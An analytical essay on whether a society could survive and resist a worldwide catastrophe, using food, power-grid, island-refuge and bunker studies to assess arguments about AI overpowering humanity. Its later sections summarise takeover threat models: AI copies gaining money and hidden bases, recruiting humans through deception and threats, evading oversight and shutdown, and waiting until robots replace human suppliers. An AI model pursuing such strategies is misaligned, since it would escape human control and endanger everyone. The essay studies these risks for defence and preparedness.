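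Nobody knows how much damage a modern economy could take and still recover without outside supply. *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (Winter, 1963), a study for the RAND Corporation, defined an economy as viable only if it could support its people and maintain its capital permanently. It offered tentative judgments about how heavy an attack would make this unlikely for an unprepared country. *Economic Recovery* (Hirshleifer, 1965), also for RAND, reached a more hopeful conclusion, that the historical record did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery. That is a reasonable reading of how often damaged countries have rebuilt, but bombed countries have always rebuilt while other countries still had working factories. The record therefore cannot show how far an economy could fall and still recover without them.

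## Who could help whom if every country were hit at once?

After most disasters, nearby towns send help. The American sociologist E.L. Quarantelli used the word "catastrophe" for an event so large that the nearby towns are victims too. If an event damaged every country at once, none could send help from outside the disaster. Research on food supply suggests that many people could still survive if the damage was uneven and governments shared what they had left. Recovery is more doubtful, because even well-placed countries import fuel and spare parts that their industries need. Researchers have hardly examined whether anyone could keep resisting an attacker in such conditions.

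### Disasters and catastrophes

Quarantelli (2000), in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena*, argued that the differences among the three should change how people plan for a crisis. In *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, he applied the distinction to Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans and the Gulf coast in 2005.

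By his criteria, a catastrophe damages most of a community's buildings, including those the emergency services use, and interrupts most everyday services at the same time. Local officials cannot do their usual work, and neighbouring communities cannot send help. News coverage lasts longer than in a disaster and spreads more rumours. National leaders also have to do more than make a symbolic visit.

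Small cities in southern Mississippi would normally have expected help from New Orleans, but they got none after Katrina flooded 80 per cent of New Orleans itself. Most of its tall buildings stood, but people could not use them because water had filled the lower floors and the power was off. Anecdotal reports suggested that only about two thirds of the police came to work and stayed. Quarantelli wrote before systematic studies had appeared and called parts of his account educated guesses, but the state of New Orleans makes it easy to believe that no help came from there.

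The Mexico City earthquake of 1985 destroyed less than 2 per cent of the city's homes, and people who lost theirs moved in with friends and relatives. But Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 per cent of the homes on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, which left few families with room to take anyone in.

Katrina's victims still had the rest of the United States, which could send soldiers, food and money, however slowly. Quarantelli's evidence is therefore about regions that could not get help from neighbouring areas but could still get it from the rest of their country. His findings about behaviour may apply more widely. He reported that people seldom panic in a catastrophe and that neighbours help one another, but that organisations assess damage more slowly and exchange poorer information than they do in a disaster. Neighbours' help can include sharing food and carrying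 the injured, but not major repairs such as rebuilding a power station.

### What governments did in the COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 reached almost every country within months, and governments everywhere wanted the same medical goods at once. Eighty countries and customs territories had banned or limited exports of masks, gloves and other goods, according to a World Trade Organization count that the South African broadcaster SABC News reported in April 2020. Of these, 72 were WTO members, more than two fifths of the membership. Only 13 members had notified the organisation, although its rules required this, so other countries could not easily tell which supplies they could still buy.

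Governments also competed for vaccines. Canada ordered several doses per resident. India, a main supplier to the international vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX, held back most of its exports from the spring of 2021, when infections there were rising fast. COVAX delivered fewer than half of the roughly two billion doses it had planned for that year.

Some cooperation continued. According to WITA's *How WTO Members Have Used Trade Measures to Expedite Access to COVID-19*, 40 WTO members removed or deferred taxes on goods needed to fight the disease. Customs officers cleared these goods faster, and quicker transit procedures helped landlocked countries obtain them. However, many of the measures only made importing easier, which mainly helps the country that adopts them. A country that allows exports during a shortage gives up supplies it could have used itself.

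The export bans are worrying because governments imposed them during a pandemic that left factories, ports and power stations undamaged, when manufacturers could still make more of whatever was short. A catastrophe that also stopped the factories would leave governments with less to share and more reason to keep it.

Countries have still helped each other in worldwide shocks when some were hit less hard than others. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia cooled much of the world. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which places could best withstand global catastrophes, credits imports from Russia with averting famine in Europe, though parts of Europe still went hungry. Russia could help because it had food to sell. As in the earlier two-region model, sharing cannot make up for a loss that leaves nobody with a surplus.

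### Food when every exporter loses crops

A country's people could survive a catastrophe even if its industry never recovered, so survival and recovery need separate evidence. Studies of food supply are mainly about survival.

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans after either a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that put 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere or a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. Most countries lost 50 to 100 per cent of their food imports after the war and 25 to 50 per cent after the loss of electricity and industry. The war reduced trade more because the soot blocked sunlight, and the resulting cooling was especially severe for the main exporters.

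The model assumes that a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its harvest. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of grain, uses 70 and exports 30. If its harvest fell by 30 per cent, its exports in the model would fall to 21 million tonnes. A government that met its own country's needs first would export nothing, and the pandemic suggests that many would do this. The model also leaves out any loss of ports, ships and fuel, so its results for the loss of industry are probably too optimistic.

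Exporters could free up a lot of food by feeding less of it to animals. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues report in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) that animal feed takes 36 per cent of the calories in the world's crops, and that biofuels and other uses take another 9 per cent. If people ate all of it, the calories available to them would rise by about 70 per cent. Argentina grows enough for some 600 million people, 13 times its population. In a severe nuclear winter it could not feed even its own people if it kept its meat and biofuel industries as they are, but without them it could feed almost four times its population. Whether Argentina could act as a patron would therefore depend partly on how much of its crops it fed to livestock.

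*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) modelled a nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot, about four times as much as in the trade study. According to a summary by García Martínez and colleagues, redirecting crops, rationing, managing stocks well and wasting less would raise the available food from 15 to 51 per cent of what the world needs. Governments would have to make such changes quickly, because the world's food stocks would last only about six months.

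The other half would have to come from sources such as seaweed, greenhouses and protein grown by microbes in factories. Many of these need working industry. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could replace its farms in this way without foreign trade. It assumes that American infrastructure is undamaged, which isolates the effect of losing agriculture but makes the study a poor guide to a war, which would also damage power stations and factories.

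### Farming after a loss of industry

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023), Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues estimated how much food the world could grow without electricity and industry. They divided farmland into cells no more than about nine kilometres across and measured how the yields of four staple crops varied with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then predicted the yields without the inputs that depend on industry.

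Diesel stored above ground would run the world's farm machinery for about a year, but leftover nitrogen fertiliser would cover only about 12 per cent of normal use. Yields would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, depending on the crop, and the loss would reach 35 to 48 per cent once stocks ran out. Parts of Europe and the Americas could lose up to 75 per cent, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer industrial supplies. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* also finds that intensive farming suffers most, and notes that many of the supplies come from only a few countries.

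These estimates may be too low. The model leaves out modern seed varieties because the data were inadequate. It also uses the yields of farms that already work without machines to predict what a mechanised farm would produce without them. Farmers who already work without machines have suitable tools, trained animals and experience. A farmer in Iowa whose tractor had run out of fuel would have none of these, at least at first. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that each working cow or ox could cultivate five hectares, though they acknowledge that most cattle are no longer bred for work.

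Even so, the losses look survivable on average if people ate the crops that now go to animals and biofuels. A 70 per cent increase in available calories, followed by a 35 to 48 per cent fall in yields, would leave the world with between 12 per cent fewer and 10 per cent more food calories than it has now. This calculation is rough because it applies losses for four crops to the whole food supply and ignores spoilage. Moving the food would be harder. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport keeps running, and without it people in large cities could starve while farms elsewhere had grain to spare.

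### Restoring electricity

Recovery, as opposed to survival, would require electricity, and a shortage of large transformers could delay it for years. Moersdorf and colleagues reported in 2023 that manufacturers needed 12 to 24 months to make one. Waits have since become longer in many countries as demand for electrical equipment has grown.

No one appears to have published a count of the world's spare large transformers. A total would be hard to interpret anyway, because many spares fit only some networks, as Ukraine has found.

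Ordinary delivery times would also understate the wait after a worldwide loss. If an event destroyed as many transformers as the world's factories make in ten years, the last customer would wait ten years even if every factory worked normally. But the factories themselves need electricity, along with steel and copper that may come from abroad. Engineers could move surviving transformers to these factories, but only where the voltages matched and heavy transport was still possible.

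The delay would depend on the kind of damage. Forecasters can warn of a solar storm, and Jehn and colleagues note in a 2026 review that operators can protect a grid by switching it off until the storm has passed. A cyberattack may disable control systems without burning out any transformers. Ukraine once recovered from Russian cyberattacks by returning its grid to manual control, which operators of newer grids may be unable to do. An attack that destroyed transformers would leave fewer such options.

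Output can also fall much further than the damage to factories suggests. In an example from the same review, Japan lost about 30 per cent of its industrial capacity in the Second World War but around 80 per cent of its production. The loss of imports by sea probably explains much of the difference. After a worldwide catastrophe, even an undamaged factory could stop because its suppliers had stopped.

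### Islands

Researchers often suggest that large, remote islands could escape the worst effects and later help others. In 2022 Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, tested which island nations could feed themselves in a nuclear winter. They reduced each country's food production per person by the crop losses another team had modelled for different amounts of soot. A country passed if it could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person a day.

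Five of the 38 island nations passed the hardest test, with 150 million tonnes of soot. The figures in the table come from an early version of the study, and some changed slightly before publication.

| Country | Food produced in a normal year (kcal per person a day) | Food produced in a severe nuclear winter (kcal per person a day) | Extra people it could feed in a severe nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|---|
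| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85,000,000 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4,160,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

The test is harsh, because scientists disagree about whether even an all-out nuclear war would produce so much soot, but it is lenient in assuming that farmers still have fuel. Australia's surplus is large, but 85 million people are only about 1 per cent of the world's population.

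Boyd and Wilson compared the islands on 13 measures, including energy, manufacturing, health and political stability. Australia ranked first and New Zealand second. Australia produces more than three times as much energy as it uses, whereas New Zealand produces about three quarters of what it needs.

New Zealand exports enough milk powder to provide about 90 per cent of its people's calories in a severe nuclear winter. But it would struggle to keep its farms, dairies and lorries running, because it relies on foreign parts for its machinery and has imported all its refined fuel since its only oil refinery closed in 2022. Boyd and Wilson describe how fuel could dwindle and irreplaceable components fail until the country was living at roughly an eighteenth-century level. They present this as a possibility, not a forecast, but it led them to concede that earlier work on island refuges, including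 their own, may not have stressed trade enough.

Fuel and parts are a problem for mainland countries too. *Nutrient supply and adequacy of macro- and micronutrients from Swedish agricultural production* lists fertiliser, fuel and spare parts for machinery among the outside supplies that Swedish food production depends on.

Preparation could solve part of the problem. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, studied Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of about 92,000 people, which is close to the median size of the world's cities. They measured its gardens and open spaces from aerial photographs and calculated which crops would yield the most calories and protein from that land.

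Farming inside the city could feed 20 per cent of its people. In a normal climate, about 1,140 hectares of potatoes just outside it could feed the rest, and another 110 hectares of oilseed rape could supply biodiesel for the farm machinery. Together these fields would cover about a third as much land as the built-up area. A severe nuclear winter would require far more land, because yields would fall to about 39 per cent of normal. The city would also need people who could farm and a biodiesel plant built before the imported fuel ran out. The study shows how a city could survive without trade, but growing enough food would not replace failed transformers or worn-out tractors.

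In a 2026 review of 152 documents, Jehn and colleagues concluded that no place could withstand every kind of global catastrophe. Australia did best, but they considered trade and international cooperation essential even there. They compared countries by how often the literature named each one as resilient or described features of resilience that it had. This measure partly reflects which countries researchers have chosen to study, so it is better for finding countries that may be resilient than for ranking them.

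Whether isolation helps or harms a country depends on the catastrophe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere, partly because they could close their borders. After a loss of industry, their distance from suppliers would hurt them. Alliances can also undo the benefit of distance. Australia, for example, could become a nuclear target because of its ties to the United States.

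Boyd and Wilson's case for islands depends on the islands escaping direct attack. Isolation may protect them from a war in the northern hemisphere, but if Australia and New Zealand were attacked at the same time, it would mainly make them harder for anyone to help.

### Bunkers and other refuges

A refuge is a stocked or self-sufficient place from which survivors of a global catastrophe could carry on. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) asked when a purpose-built refuge would make the difference between recovery and permanent collapse. It would do so only if the people inside survived the catastrophe and could then help civilisation recover when people outside could not.

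Beckstead found that few of the catastrophes other writers had proposed met these conditions. Some, including runaway AI, would probably kill the people in the refuge as well. Others would leave so many survivors outside that the refuge would add little. He considered whether only people in refuges might survive an engineered pandemic or bombs designed to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt, but he doubted that either could kill everyone else.

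Many people already have protection from some catastrophes. Beckstead mentions submarine crews, more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, and Switzerland's communal shelters, which held food for about four and a half months. The uncontacted peoples could survive without modern industry, but they might be less likely to rebuild it.

A refuge could be most useful in a famine or after a social collapse. Its food would be a tiny part of what remained in the world, but a secret or isolated refuge might keep its stores while people elsewhere fought over theirs. It could also bring together skilled people, food and tools that would otherwise be scattered. But Beckstead guessed that preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or preparing to expand food production, would do more good than building refuges.

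Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra were more hopeful in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015). They wanted refuges, underground or in space, that could run without any contact with the Earth's surface, to protect the occupants from both the catastrophe and hostile survivors. They suggested making food chemically and placing underground refuges near flowing groundwater or in ice, which would carry away waste heat.

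The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Baum and colleagues mainly worked out how a refuge could keep its occupants alive, whereas Beckstead asked whether the world would need one. Neither showed how a small group could restore modern industry. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, thought a hundred survivors could not support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. He suggested including hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in a refuge. Their descendants might need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, so such a refuge could prevent extinction without bringing recovery on any timescale its occupants would care about.

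### Could anyone keep resisting?

Most of this research concerns hazards that do not react to people, such as soot clouds and solar storms. An attacker could search for survivors and strike again if engineers repaired a substation. Estimates of how many people would survive a nuclear winter or a power failure are therefore weak evidence of whether survivors could organise resistance. People might survive in a bunker for years, for example, without being able to affect the attacker.

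The bunkers governments built to keep working after a nuclear attack come closer to a means of organised resistance. Beckstead reports that the United States spent billions of dollars on them during the Cold War, though secrecy makes their present condition hard to judge. Leaders might have too little warning to reach them. American nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days with over 100 people aboard, but they eventually need food and maintenance from a port.

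Resistance across a large area would also require communications. Jehn and colleagues recommend networks of shortwave radios and satellites hardened against electromagnetic pulses. They think some armed forces probably have such systems but that civilians are less well equipped. Local groups could act without such systems. In his SSRC essay, Quarantelli described hospitals, hotels and households in New Orleans making their own decisions after Katrina, and thought it unrealistic to control them centrally. That independence might help people evade an attacker, but it would be less useful for rebuilding a national grid, because operators have to coordinate even to restart one.

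Fighting would also use supplies that people needed to survive. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that diesel stored above ground amounts to about 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent and that the world's farms need 111 million tonnes a year. If farms used a full year's supply and no refinery restarted, about 36 million tonnes would remain for everything else that runs on diesel, including generators, army vehicles and the lorries that carry food to cities.

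## Does the bombing record show that AI could not overpower humanity?

It does not. Most of the societies usually cited for withstanding bombing had help from countries the attacker did not bomb, and in every case the attacker wanted a government to give in. AI systems that attacked every country at once would leave nobody outside to help, and they might not need anyone to give in. However, the better-known arguments that humanity would survive such an attack don't rely on bombing, so this doesn't refute them.

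The attack itself is still hypothetical. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Developers are deliberately improving at least long-term planning, because it makes AI more useful. The article also cites recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

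### Why killing everyone would be hard

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. The study considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that even launching all the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand people could eventually repopulate the Earth.

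The team found that the hypothesis was only partly right. It concluded that engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, though isolated communities would be hard to reach, and that certain industrial gases could make the planet too hot to live on. Vermeer therefore considers extinction immensely difficult to cause, but not impossible. The team thinks an AI would fail unless it had the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, human help and concealment, and the ability to carry on after the society that supported it had collapsed.

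Forecasters have raised similar objections. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) debated threats to humanity and estimated their likelihood. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent.

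The tournament counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction. Sceptics replied that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about 10,000 belong to peoples who don't depend on the outside world at all. One team thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than people have to exterminate raccoons. This is a good argument that humanity would not go extinct, but an AI could ignore the villagers and still rule everyone else.

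By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Their low estimates of extinction may therefore rest partly on expecting AI to progress too slowly. In a survey after the tournament, they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at about 0.2 per cent, but at 1 per cent if AI able to replace human workers arrived by 2070. The argument about scattered people doesn't depend on how soon such AI arrives. Accuracy on the settled questions was also unrelated to participants' views of long-term risk.

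The Institute later had sceptics debate people who were more concerned about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the two groups remained roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe. They were closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, with a median forecast of 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent in the other group. The long time span explains some of the agreement, but evidently many people who doubt that AI will kill everyone don't think humanity is safe from it.

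Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, bases his argument on defensive technology instead. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one ending, a superhuman AI kills most people with biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the attacker gains extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

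Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and stronger immunity by 1.5. Together, these would reduce it 18-fold, enough to stop even measles from spreading. People would not need to defeat the AI outright, since a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose.

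Buterin's case depends on three conditions. Local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable their defences by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He calls his arguments speculative and says they become stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive.

None of these people appeals to the Blitz or to Hanoi. Vermeer's team considered how much harm particular weapons could do, the forecasters stressed logistics, and Buterin relies on technology that people have not yet installed. Like those who make the popular argument from bombing, they believe that humans are resilient, but their arguments are mostly about survival and defence rather than will. Britain's need for American supplies therefore doesn't change Vermeer's estimate of how many people would survive a nuclear war.

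### Defeat without extinction

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, counts humanity as defeated if AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Humanity could be defeated in this sense without going extinct, for example if some people survived in a forest or a bunker. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems work together against humanity, and asks whether they could win.

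He thinks AIs could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. Suppose training an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely from a computer takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running it takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing used for training could then run the AI for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could look for ways to run more copies on each one.

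Karnofsky took these figures from a forecasting model, so they show only the possible scale. Three hundred million AI office workers also could not hold territory without machines or human helpers. Karnofsky expects people to provide much of both, because they will profit from letting AI run companies, robots and military equipment. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much of the physical economy AI already controls when a conflict begins.

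He doesn't discuss bombed societies, but their history supports him in one respect. Britain, North Vietnam and Ukraine all replaced losses with goods from countries whose economies still worked, so their endurance is no evidence that people could replace their losses if AI systems attacked everywhere.

The evidence about people's will to resist carries over better to a conflict with AI. Soviet leaders in 1942, German leaders in 1945 and Hamas in 2025 all still refused to submit after much of civilian life had broken down. Many people would probably refuse to submit to AI systems too, but refusing would not restore their electricity.

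Humanity would not necessarily lose just because it had no patron. Britain needed one because it had too few factories, farms and dollars for the war it was fighting. Humanity would start with all the world's factories and farms, so it might not need outside help if the attack were small relative to those resources.

### An attacker that may not need surrender

Bombed governments could frustrate their attackers by refusing to give in, because only those governments could grant what the attackers wanted, such as a withdrawal from Kosovo. An AI that wanted land, electricity and computers could take them if it had enough machines. It would need to incapacitate people rather than persuade them to submit, and how rarely bombed governments submit is not evidence about whether it could do that.

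The record is more relevant to an AI that still needed people to run power stations and repair machines, because bombing has been a poor way to gain cooperation. Conquest has been more effective. Germany used soldiers and police to make millions of foreigners work for it, and an AI would need robots or human collaborators to do the same.

Paying people would be easier than bombing them into submission. Employees often know little about who owns the company they work for, and Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit human allies through pay, promises, threats and deception. Londoners in 1940 knew who was attacking them, but people who did not realise they were working for an enemy would have no reason to resist it, however stubborn they were.

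Even the argument from scattered survivors is weaker if the AI can wait. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI that had taken control could take its time, because humanity would probably never regain control. Remote communities might then delay extinction without preventing it. But this assumes that the AI would keep control, and over centuries it could break down or face a rival. Scattered survivors would matter most in that case, because they could rebuild.

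### Attacking everywhere at once

An AI might be too weak to attack the whole world at once. If its forces were fixed in size, spreading them over more countries would thin them out, as in the earlier two-region model. Attacking one country at a time would avoid this problem, but it would leave the others free to act as patrons.

One answer is that the means of attack may already be in every country. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots, including driverless cars and drones, could be one software update away from serving a hostile AI. If many machines had the same flaw, the AI could exploit it wherever people used them. A country with twice as many robots could then face twice as many attackers, so the attack would grow with the number of targets instead of being spread more thinly across them.

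That danger is easy to exaggerate. Robots come from many manufacturers, most can do only a few tasks, and all need power and repair. Vermeer and colleagues think existing security practices, properly applied, could reduce the risks from most robots. They are more worried about agile, dexterous robots controlled by AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. That combination did not exist when they wrote. They want manufacturers to build specialised machines where possible, and governments to set minimum security requirements and ban the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

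Russia's campaign against Ukraine better shows the scale that flying weapons have reached. By the autumn of 2026 Russia was launching thousands of jet-powered drones a month, but this depended on a state's factories, workers and launch crews. An AI would have to take over such a system or build its own. Even drone attacks on that scale have not made Ukraine submit.

The attacker might also not need to be strong everywhere. To win, it would have to defeat the armed forces and governments that could stop it, and a few states hold most of the world's military power. It could leave small countries and remote villages until later. This would make the attack easier and the dispersal of ordinary people less useful militarily.

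Confusion could help the attacker too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025 for about 50 officials, former officials and analysts. The participants played senior American officials after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories.

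Before they knew this, the players had to choose between incompatible responses. They wanted to prepare to confront China around Taiwan if it was responsible, but to work with China at once to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. A wrong guess could therefore have set two possible patrons against each other just when they most needed to cooperate. Players also thought the government had a poor ability to shut down infected machines, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. RAND wrote the scenario, so the exercise isn't evidence that such an attack is likely. The doubts about shutting down machines deserve more weight because many of the players had worked in government.

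### The attacker's own supply lines

AI systems run on computers that need electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips. At present people provide all of these, so an AI that wrecked the human economy would soon lose its own supplies. The German air force could bomb British power stations because its own electricity came from elsewhere, but an AI that depended on the same grid as its victims could not destroy that grid without losing its own power.

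This dependence may be humanity's best protection for now. Vermeer's fourth requirement for extinction concerns it, and some of the tournament's forecasters expected the major military powers to take advantage of it by attacking while an AI was still trying to gain control of chip factories, mines and robot production. Karnofsky accepts that governments could do great damage by striking the few places where most of the servers are, if they recognised the threat in time.

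He answers that AI systems would first look for a safe base. They could use human allies to buy property, or take over a company's servers while appearing to work normally. Governments might hesitate to attack a base with enough weapons and human allies, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The base would then be a sanctuary as China was during the Vietnam War, within range but too risky to bomb. Hiding the base would be harder, because data centres large enough for millions of AI workers need power lines and cooling that are difficult to conceal.

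Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that data centres may stand inside cities. Attacking them could then kill many civilians. Cutting off the data centres' electricity might kill fewer people, but it could also cut power to hospitals and water pumps on the same grid. The players in RAND's exercises wanted to shut systems down but did not know how much harm this would do to everyone else.

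An attacker could also rely on existing stocks for a while. Chips already in use would keep working if the chip factories stopped, much as Serbia fought for eleven weeks with equipment it already owned. Cutting off new chips would therefore weaken AI systems slowly, while city dwellers would be in trouble much sooner without food deliveries.

AI systems would no longer need human workers if robots could mine materials, make chips, run power stations and build more robots. The model of repair and destruction would also apply to the AI systems' equipment. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 per cent of it wears out each month, people destroy another 3 per cent and robots replace 4 per cent. The equipment would then shrink by 1 per cent a month and halve in just under six years. If robots could replace 6 per cent a month, it would grow. A fairly small improvement in robot industry could therefore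 decide whether human resistance was enough.

People have commercial reasons to build that industry themselves. Vermeer and colleagues cite a forecast that humanoid robots could be widely used within a decade, partly to fill expected labour shortages. They also warn that if robots take over maintenance, too few trained people may be left to restore services after an attack. Ukraine's grid has survived because its own crews keep repairing it. A country that had handed this work to robots would be less able to repair damage, and the attacker would also need less human help.

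An AI that planned ahead would therefore have good reason to wait until robots could replace its human suppliers. Waiting has risks, since people might discover its intentions or build a rival. But the AI's dependence on people protects them only while it lasts, and people are working to end that dependence for their own reasons.

### Other AI systems as patrons

If an AI attacked every state, none would be left to act as a patron, but other AI systems might take that role, and Buterin's defence relies on this. He imagines a strong AI installing protection against disease, and personal AI systems warning their users when a more powerful AI tries to manipulate them. He also expects AI to help developers find flaws in their software before attackers can use them.

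An AI patron would be most useful in preventing damage, as Patriot missiles are in Ukraine. It could design a vaccine or fix faulty software in many countries at once, if networks still worked and people trusted it. Replacing burned-out electrical transformers would be much harder, because that requires working factories. The AI would also lack the sanctuary that American factories had in 1940, because its computers would be within the attacker's reach, and possibly in the same data centre as the attacker's own.

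Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among AI systems would help people if the systems were willing to coordinate against them. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of the AI systems compared with that of humans, and a second AI would be another attacker rather than a patron. This objection is decisive if AI systems do side with each other against people, but Karnofsky assumes this without trying to show it.

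Goldstein describes how such an alliance could form. AI systems might begin with small joint actions, such as labor strikes at companies that use them, and then pool money for research that benefits them all. Later they might protect one another and collect taxes by force. If an alliance formed this way, people would have time to notice. Copies of a single system, like the 300 million workers in Karnofsky's calculation, could skip most of these steps because they would already share goals.

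AI systems with different designs and ways of reasoning might find it harder to form an alliance. Goldstein illustrates the difficulty with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which twenty people fail to overpower one man with six bullets because they cannot coordinate. He also suggests giving AI systems some rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries instead of with each other. Neither idea has had a real test. Systems from competing companies may also be more alike than their owners suppose if the companies train them in similar ways.

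An AI might defend people without caring about them. The United States supplied the Soviet Union because both were fighting Germany, and an AI might likewise protect people because it feared a stronger rival. Such patrons can change sides, as Serbia found in 1999. An AI strong enough to rescue humanity might also be strong enough to overpower it afterward, much as the Soviet army drove the Germans out of eastern Europe and then kept much of the region under Soviet control for more than forty years.

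Buterin therefore wants several AI systems of similar strength, and security that local authorities can run for themselves. He fears that if a single dominant AI, even one built with good intentions, turned out to have the wrong goals, nothing could stop it. In his view, a patron is possible only if the second-strongest AI is not far behind the strongest. However, spreading powerful AI more widely would also give more people the chance to misuse it or lose control of it.

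### Why a war might or might not start

AI systems that could defeat humanity might still prefer a deal. Goldstein explores this with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why most conflicts end without fighting. In the model, AI systems and humanity divide resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d*, and the AI side wins the rest with probability *p*. The AI side can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and humanity can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

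The two sides' expected shares from war add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the 1 they could share in peace. Some peaceful division is therefore always better for both sides, if they agree about *p* and can trust each other. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, each can expect 0.4 from fighting, so any deal that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

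In the model, an AI's dependence on people also favours peace, because a war that stopped the power stations would destroy much of what the AI wanted. That would make *d* large and leave more room for a deal. Once robots could keep the power on, war would destroy less of what the AI wanted.

Goldstein thinks agreement about *p* is especially unlikely because AI abilities are hard to measure, the two sides have never fought, and people may not believe that software could beat them. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and *d* is 20 per cent, each expects 0.56 from war. These expectations add up to 1.12, so no division of 1 can satisfy both. Treating the bombing record as proof that humanity could not lose would make this kind of mistake more likely.

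Rapid AI progress creates a second obstacle, because a side that is growing stronger can demand better terms later. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1, war destroys a fifth of the resources, and humanity's chance of winning falls from 70 per cent in the first period to 10 per cent in the second. If humanity fights in the first period, and the winner keeps what is left in both, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period and count on only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 in the second, for a total of 1.08. Humanity would therefore do better to attack at once, even if the AI offered it everything in the first period, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

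The model applies to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. Goldstein notes that it does not apply when one side is vastly stronger, as people are when they step on an anthill. It also assumes that both sides act rationally, so it does not cover wars that begin through panic or error.

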